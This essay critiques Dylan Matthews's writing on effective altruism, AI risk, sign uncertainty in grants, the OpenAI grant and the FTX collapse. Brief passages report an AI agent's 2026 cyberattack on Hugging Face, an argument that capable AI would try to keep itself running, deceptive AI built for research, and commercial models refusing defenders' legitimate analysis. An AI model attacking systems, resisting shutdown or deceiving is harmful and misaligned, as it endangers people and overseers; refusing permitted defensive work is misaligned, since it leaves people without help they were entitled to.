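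AI has since advanced enough that Matthews's decision to take it seriously looks right. In 2026 an AI agent carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the blogger henryaj in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*. Matthews wrote in April that companies were on track to spend $650–700 billion on AI infrastructure that year. Leopold Aschenbrenner had predicted $520 billion in a 2024 report that many people thought far too bold.

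The 2022 survey is less clear about how bad things might get. The median respondent put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent. A quarter said zero, and 48 percent said 10 percent or more. Small changes in wording also made a large difference. One group gave a median of 5 percent for AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Another gave 10 percent for the same outcome through a failure to control AI, which is only one way it could happen. These answers are good evidence that many researchers were worried, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers.

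### Why AI, and why now

Matthews addresses critics who ask why anyone would work on AI when climate change is already happening and many people are desperately poor. The harshest call longtermism a con, an excuse to do interesting computer science instead of helping people in the Global South. Milder critics fear that longtermism will cut effective altruists off from the everyday practice of helping others.

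He answers mainly by admitting that he used to be one of these critics. This is disarming, but he never compares the causes. He could have applied the movement's own test of neglectedness to climate change, which already gets far more people and money. His substantive argument is that a date around 2060 is "not even the long-term future", because he expects to be alive then, and that people who expect uncontrollable machines that soon have good reason to "panic and spend big".

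That argument depends very little on longtermism. If the survey's 5 percent meant a 5 percent chance of everyone dying, the expected toll among 8 billion living people would be 400 million. But a donor can't tell from that figure whether a particular gift would reduce the toll, and Matthews's doubts begin with that question.

Many of the surveyed researchers had similar doubts. AI Impacts asked them about Russell's argument that a capable system might pursue goals that don't quite match human values, and would try to keep itself running to achieve them. Fifty-eight percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But only 27 percent thought working on it now was more valuable than working on other AI problems, while 40 percent thought it was less valuable. Fifty-seven percent thought it was harder.

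### When help might do harm

Matthews wrote in August 2022 that he accepted AI safety as an urgent problem but had "much less faith" that anyone had a tractable way to address it. He saw the case for funding many approaches when nobody knows what works, in the hope that one succeeds. But he thought this could fail under "sign uncertainty", when a project has a reasonable chance of making the problem worse.

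Some invented numbers make the difference clear. Suppose each project has a 10 percent chance of a gain of 1 and otherwise does nothing. Ten such projects have an expected gain of 1, and if they are independent there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one works. Now suppose that each project has a 60 percent chance of a gain of 1 and a 40 percent chance of a loss of 1.5:

(0.6 × 1) − (0.4 × 1.5) = 0

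Funding ten or a hundred of these projects still has an expected value of zero. The result also depends heavily on the estimated chance of success. At 65 percent each project is worth 0.125, and at 55 percent it is worth −0.125. Experimenting can still be worthwhile if the funder notices failures early. If stopping bad projects limits the loss on each to 0.5, each project's expected value rises to 0.4. So Matthews's objection is strongest for harms that nobody can reverse, such as speeding up a race to build advanced AI.

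His example was the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017. He wrote that the grant was meant to help create an environment for technical safety research but might simply have sped up progress towards dangerous AI. By 2022 OpenAI had built the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E.

Open Philanthropy (2017) gave a rather different main reason for the grant. It paid $10 million a year for three years, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member were to oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership. The phrase about a research environment comes from its list of reasons why organisations like OpenAI would matter. Matthews leaves out the board seat, which was central to the case for the grant. Open Philanthropy also argued that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI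 would probably be extraordinarily important. That was a good forecast, but it makes the question of harm more serious, because helping an important developer could do more damage than helping an obscure one. Open Philanthropy acknowledges in its account that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing AI, but doesn't weigh the risk of speeding that work up.

It does disclose that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI wanted the endorsement more than the money.

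If he was right, the money may have accelerated very little. A contributor to the forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* recalls that Sam Altman of OpenAI was happy to have Open Philanthropy join but not worried if it declined. A commenter there says it is a misunderstanding to think OpenAI might not have existed without the grant. The commenter also says that Karnofsky pressed the leadership to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to establish what difference any board member makes. The benefit is therefore about as uncertain as the harm, and Matthews's "We just don't know" still seems a fair verdict on the grant.

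It's less convincing as a verdict on the whole field. Matthews doesn't answer Carey's 2015 point that people could also work on forecasting, strategy and persuading politicians, and that it would be odd if every approach raised the risk.

Partly because of these doubts, Matthews had not started giving to AI or longtermist causes by August 2022. He wrote that with bed nets, he knew for sure that he was helping and not hurting. That certainty covers only the near future, since Lenman's point about cluelessness applies to bed nets too. Matthews's reasoning also doesn't obviously extend from AI to all longtermist causes. For instance, it is hard to see how screening wastewater for new viruses would cause a pandemic, so a donor worried mainly about doing harm could have supported that.

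### What Matthews has said since

In July 2023 Matthews published *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, a long article on Anthropic, an AI company that Amodei had co-founded after leaving OpenAI. Matthews (2023) described researchers who built deceptive AI systems to learn how to prevent deception. He called alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people ask of them, one of the most important challenges in the field. He also considered whether Anthropic's approach would make AI safer or just more powerful, the same doubt he had about the OpenAI grant.

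His April 2026 post is much more contrite. He says it is "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong in 2015, and he tries to work out why. He had assumed that mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for AI if it were so important, and he had distrusted anything that resembled futurism. He now puts much more trust in the people who predicted transformative AI over a decade ago. One reason is that two forecasters from those circles, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, made very accurate predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025, though they badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. He remains extremely sceptical of forecasts that the economy will grow by 30 percent a year, but he no longer dismisses them outright.

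Matthews's self-criticism is honest, but he may be generalising too far. Someone can be very good at predicting what AI will do and still have no idea how to make it safer. He names two people whose bet on AI succeeded: Chris Olah, who more or less founded the study of what happens inside AI models and co-founded Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who shapes the personality of its model Claude. They have clearly been influential, but that does not settle whether they have reduced the danger. Matthews wrote the post while working for Open Philanthropy's successor, though not on AI.

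henryaj made this objection in reply. Amodei and Christiano, the two researchers in Open Philanthropy's disclosure, helped invent a method of training AI models on human feedback. They meant it to make AI safer, but it also helped turn raw language models into useful assistants, and so into products. Amodei then pushed OpenAI to build much larger models while some of his colleagues were sceptical. henryaj concedes that all this might have happened anyway. Even safeguards can backfire, as Hugging Face found after the attack in 2026. Its staff asked leading commercial models to help analyse what the attacker had done, and the models refused because their guardrails couldn't tell a defender from a hacker. The company used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

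Matthews doesn't discuss sign uncertainty in the 2026 post. Nor does he say whether he has started giving to AI safety.

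## What the movement's grants, politics and the FTX collapse showed

Besides his doubts about what AI grants would do, Matthews worried in August 2022 about where effective altruism's money came from. He put the movement's resources at roughly $26.6 billion, made up entirely of Tuna and Moskovitz's $13.8 billion and Bankman-Fried's $12.8 billion.

### Two fortunes

That was more than the Ford Foundation had, but it was shaky. Bankman-Fried's estimated wealth had dropped from $25.9 billion in March to $8.1 billion in June before partly recovering. Moskovitz was worth less than half his peak of the year before.

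Open Philanthropy had given over $480 million to longtermist causes since 2015. Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation had made more than $1.7 billion in public grants in total, so most of their giving went elsewhere. The FTX Future Fund, which Bankman-Fried financed, gave out $132 million in its first four months, about six times Open Philanthropy's average rate. All of that money went to causes that were at least nominally longtermist. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) named a team of four people, who received around 1,700 applications in their first open round. They also gave more than 100 outsiders their own budgets to distribute.

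Matthews used a married couple, Jeff Kaufman and Julia Wise, to show how this affected ordinary donors. They gave away $400,000 in 2021, more than half their income, but Open Philanthropy gave over a thousand times as much that year. Kaufman, whom Matthews had profiled in 2013 for earning to give, left his job at Google in 2022 to work on detecting pandemics, partly because the movement no longer seemed to need his donations as much.

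Matthews ended the August article afraid that it could "all come crashing down", because so much depended on the actions and fortunes of a handful of donors. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, and nearly half of the $26.6 billion was gone. He was right about the dependence, but he had been thinking of falling markets and bad management and hadn't foreseen fraud. Fortune (2022) reported that grantees were scrambling to cover budget shortfalls. The Future Fund's team resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised.

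The older part of the movement had clearer results. In December Matthews reported that GiveWell had directed over $518 million to its top charities in 2021, and that four of them had saved 57,000 lives that year, by GiveWell's estimates. For longtermist grants he could report only the amounts granted. Nobody can count the pandemics that didn't happen, so the lack of measured results doesn't mean the grants failed, but it helps explain why he kept giving to GiveWell's charities.

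Matthews's August article described MacAskill as "on staff" at the Future Fund, but "adviser" is probably more accurate. Matthews's wording was a fair reading of the launch announcement, which listed MacAskill as part of the team. The resignation letter MacAskill signed with Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, also says "We are no longer employed by the Future Fund". But according to Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018*, MacAskill described his role as that of an unpaid adviser. Even as an adviser, he was helping to direct a large fund for the cause his book promoted.

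### Politics and the Flynn campaign

Matthews argued that longtermism depends on politics more than global poverty work does. If a government won't act on malaria, a charity can buy bed nets and hand them out. Nobody can buy protection from a pandemic or a dangerous AI system in the same way, because it takes laws, regulators and public spending. But longtermism is harder to explain to voters. "We should spend more to save people in poor countries" makes sense to most Americans, even if they disagree, but Matthews thought that speaking for trillions of people who might live millions of years from now did not.

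His example was Carrick Flynn, who ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022. Flynn had co-founded a centre for AI governance at Oxford and cared a great deal about pandemics, so effective altruists saw a chance to get a champion into the House. Protect Our Future, a political committee financed mainly by Bankman-Fried, spent $10 million on him. The Portland newspaper *Willamette Week* then ran a cover story presenting the campaign as a crypto billionaire's attempt to buy a seat. Bankman-Fried had been lobbying Congress on crypto regulation, which made the accusation easy to believe. Flynn lost the Democratic primary to Andrea Salinas, a state representative.

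Defector's *Sam Bankman-Fried Is Where Media Patronage Was Always Headed* quotes an account of the spending from The Intercept. House Majority PAC, which works to elect Democrats to the House, put $1 million into Flynn's campaign at about the time Bankman-Fried gave the PAC $6 million. The Intercept thought this looked like a quid pro quo. After Flynn lost the primary, the PAC spent over $3.25 million helping Salinas win the general election.

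The Flynn race is weak evidence that longtermism is hard to sell. Voters could distrust a candidate backed by the crypto billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried without having a view on the far future, and pandemic prevention should have been an easy subject two years after Covid arrived. Matthews himself attributes most of the damage to Bankman-Fried's business interests. The race is better evidence for his warning about relying on a few rich people, since Bankman-Fried's reputation hurt Flynn.

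Shaw (2025) reported that two large Democratic-aligned committees, Future Forward and Women Vote, refunded more than $4.4 million to the FTX bankruptcy estate in February 2025, more than two years after the collapse and only under pressure from federal prosecutors.

### What Matthews blamed after the collapse

In his December article, Matthews rejected several popular explanations for FTX's collapse. He thought longtermism was not to blame. Bankman-Fried's charities and Open Philanthropy had spent their longtermist money overwhelmingly on specific threats that anyone could want to prevent, chiefly pandemics and AI. Bankman-Fried had also been eager to support nuclear security as older funders withdrew.

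"Overwhelmingly" is a bit generous. The philosopher Alice Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, lists Future Fund commitments of $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which MacAskill advised, and about $7 million to fellowships, prizes and the like. That comes to $36 million, over a fifth of the roughly $160 million the fund gave in 2022. Some of it may have reached work on specific threats, since Longview also makes grants on nuclear risk, but a good deal of the money went to building up the movement and its institutions. Longtermism's leading advocate was advising a fund that supported his own organisations, which is relevant to Crary's charge that longtermism is an ideology.

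Alexander Zaitchik had mocked longtermism in *The New Republic* as the "parlor philosophy of choice among the Silicon Valley jet-pack set". An idea's popularity among rich people might be a reason to check whether it flatters them, though it is no evidence that the idea is false. Matthews quoted the line and blamed longtermists for inviting the mockery. Philosophers had defined the idea in public, and academic philosophy rewards people for defending surprising conclusions with memorable thought experiments. When Bostrom argues in a journal that utilitarians should give priority to colonising the galaxy, he is exploring what a theory implies. Matthews feared that effective altruists, who had suddenly become rich, had begun to treat such papers as plans.

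Richard Chappell, a philosopher sympathetic to effective altruism, partly agreed with this criticism. He accepted that the movement was immature, too dismissive of established institutions and badly in need of guardrails. But he denied that philosophy was the problem, because nothing in philosophy implies that a philosopher-king should run a company, and he thought the trouble with philosopher-kings was mostly their power. He said that replacing thirty-year-old philosophers with equally young anticapitalist activists would have done no good. The movement instead needed older people who knew how institutions work, and a sensible division of labour between those with ideas and those who carry them out.

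Chappell's argument is stronger. The philosophers at the Future Fund were giving money away, while the theft took place at a company they didn't run. Matthews offers no example of a strange philosophy paper that led to a bad grant, and he defends the grants himself. If the money went to sensible work on pandemics, the philosophers can't have corrupted the grant-making very much.

Matthews had a stronger case about the lack of separation between Bankman-Fried and his charities. People from Bankman-Fried's charitable or political networks sometimes pitched ideas to Matthews and copied Bankman-Fried on the emails. The Ford and Rockefeller foundations don't work like that. Matthews thought Bankman-Fried's disgrace wouldn't have tainted the groups he supported if he had given his fortune to an outside foundation, and cited Open Philanthropy as the model.

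This would have helped with the taint more than with the money, because the bankruptcy estate could pursue stolen funds from any kind of charity. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom outside the movement, had received $1.6 million of a planned $5 million grant from the Bankman-Fried family foundation. It first said it would return the money and later reached an agreement with the FTX debtors (ProPublica, 2022). Effective Ventures, the parent organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to repay $26.8 million, according to Batycka's *FTX-backed charity returns $27m following Bankman-Fried’s fraud revelation*.

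Matthews didn't want the movement to refuse billionaires' money. American unions are shrinking, he argued, and few good laws have a corporate lobby behind them, so campaigns for change usually depend on rich donors. He pointed to the Garland Fund, whose money helped pay for the legal strategy that ended in *Brown v. Board of Education*. He also cited the scholar Megan Ming Francis, who contends that the fund pushed the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, away from its campaign against lynching and towards school desegregation. In *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò and Joshua Stein see the same danger in effective altruism, warning that it could become "a lab and playground for wealthy donors". Matthews is right that refusing all such money would be costly, but a charity can also set conditions on accepting it or vet the donor more carefully first.

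### Double or nothing

Matthews's most serious charge was that Bankman-Fried had followed utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most wellbeing, without any rule against harming people in the process. Matthews thought it increasingly likely that belief in utilitarianism and effective altruism had led Bankman-Fried to engage in extreme misconduct.

His best evidence was a podcast interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen described a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of losing everything. Bankman-Fried said he would keep playing. Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2 percent:

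(0.51 × 2) + (0.49 × 0) = 1.02

After ten rounds, the expected value and the chance that anything is left are:

1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22 Earths

0.51¹⁰ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12 percent

Both numbers are correct. About one player in 840 ends up with 1,024 Earths, and everyone else has destroyed the world. That rare outcome is the only reason the average looks good. After 100 rounds the expected value is over 7 Earths, but the chance of survival is about 6 in 10³⁰.

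Matthews calls this the St. Petersburg paradox. In the original version, a single game has an infinite expected prize, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. Bankman-Fried's game is similar, but its flaw is that he stakes everything every round. If a gambler with the same odds could choose the stake and wanted the fastest long-run growth, they would bet about 2 percent of their money each round.

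Matthews doesn't mention that the game is also a problem for longtermism. Someone who ranks actions purely by expected value has to accept every round, even though repeated play makes extinction almost certain. Greaves and MacAskill's calculations for their imaginary philanthropist use expected value in the same way. So Matthews is too easy on strong longtermism. The milder claim in MacAskill's book is less vulnerable to this objection, since a person can care a great deal about the long-run future and still refuse to gamble with it.

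To connect Bankman-Fried's podcast answer to the crime, Matthews relied on an unconfirmed account of a staff meeting at Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Its chief executive, Caroline Ellison, reportedly explained a choice from early that summer between letting Alameda default and using FTX customers' money to rescue it. David Dalrymple, a researcher whom Matthews cites, described the rescue as double or nothing because it would save both companies or sink both, when letting Alameda default could have preserved FTX.

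Even a utilitarian who counted all the likely harms should probably have refused that bet. If FTX was worth four times as much as Alameda, risking FTX to save Alameda made sense only if the chance of success was above 80 percent, before counting the harm to customers and to every cause that depended on Bankman-Fried. This suggests that overconfidence and a willingness to take other people's money did at least as much damage as utilitarian theory. Matthews partly allows for this by adding "hubris" to his charge. His remedy, a firm constraint against certain harms, is a good one because it works even when someone misjudges the odds.

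Effective altruists had already put that constraint in writing. After the collapse, MacAskill posted passages from *What We Owe the Future* to show that he had rejected the idea that good ends always justify harmful means. The New Republic quotes his advice that it is "particularly important to avoid doing harm". In *FTX*, the blog The Intrinsic Perspective argued instead that Bankman-Fried embodied the movement's hardcore ideals. The two positions can be reconciled, since a movement can publish sound warnings and still admire people who ignore them.

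### What was known in 2022, and what came later

Matthews published his diagnosis on December 12, while the facts were still coming out, and wrote that at least $1 billion in client money had gone missing. The *New Yorker* article *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity* put the losses at around $8–10 billion or more. A spokesperson denied that Bankman-Fried had knowingly used customers' deposits to support trades. Bahamian police arrested him that week, and US prosecutors brought eight charges. A jury convicted him in 2023. Wenar (2024), in *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, reports that he was sentenced to 25 years for fraud and money laundering.

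The jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud without having to decide why he committed it or which moral theory he held. But Ellison's testimony supported Matthews. She told the court that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and thought rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" had no place in that view. She had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors, which gave her a reason to blame him, but her account fits what he had said in public.

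Other evidence points to Bankman-Fried's character rather than to philosophy. In November 2022 he sent Matthews's Vox colleague Kelsey Piper dismissive messages about "ethics", which many readers took as proof that his altruism had been a sham. A former Alameda employee, commenting under the Future Fund's resignation letter, didn't think effective altruism had caused Bankman-Fried's character flaws, and said he had always seemed more interested in power than in doing good. The commenter admitted that this was a guess, but also remembered his disregard for legal safeguards and his belief that rules didn't apply to him.

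A group of senior people left Alameda in 2018 after a conflict with Bankman-Fried, and some of them had serious concerns about how he ran it. Semafor reported in November 2022 that effective altruists had debated his ethics at the time. In March 2023, TIME reported that leaders of the movement had received repeated warnings about him from 2018 onwards and had apparently dismissed them. Matthews's December article doesn't mention the 2018 dispute, which would have given Matthews a stronger case than the one about philosophers, because ignoring warnings about a major donor is the kind of failure that better institutions are supposed to prevent.

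Some outsiders were more careful. Our World in Data, the source of Matthews's figure for future people, turned down a $7.5 million offer from the Future Fund during due diligence, according to Financial Advisor's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*. The organization didn't say what, if anything, it had found. Professional investors with far more at stake also missed the fraud, so charities had some excuse for missing it.

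The FTX collapse is good evidence that the movement's warnings against harmful means were not enough to restrain one very powerful member. But we can't tell from one scandal how often an idea leads people to do wrong. Plenty of people commit fraud without having read any moral philosophy, and thousands of people who took the movement's ideas seriously gave away part of their salaries and harmed nobody. The collapse also has no bearing on whether future people matter.

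### The grant to Future Perfect

Matthews had a conflict of interest in writing about these subjects. Building a Stronger Future, the Bankman-Fried family foundation, awarded Future Perfect $200,000 in August 2022 for a reporting project the following year. Matthews disclosed the grant in both articles, though he gave the amount only in December. He said Vox kept full editorial control. He wished Future Perfect hadn't taken the money, but did not think the decision had been wrong given what they knew then.

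The grant doesn't seem to have softened Matthews's treatment of Bankman-Fried. Even in August he called the Flynn campaign a big blunder that threatened to make the whole movement look like a cover for crypto interests. The conflict of interest matters more to his December defence of taking billionaires' money, because that argument also defended his own section of Vox. Defector called the article "an arrogant defense of EA and its priors", which is unfair because the article includes several pages of criticism. Defector was more persuasive in arguing that such grants leave newsrooms dependent on rich patrons even when nobody interferes with the coverage, much the same complaint Matthews had made about effective altruism.

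Vox had spent $14,000 of the grant before FTX failed. In December 2022 a spokesperson promised to hand over the remaining $186,000 "if and when a restitution fund is created" (Anchorage Daily News, *Media companies start returning money linked to former CEO*, 2022). There seems to be no public record of whether Vox has paid.
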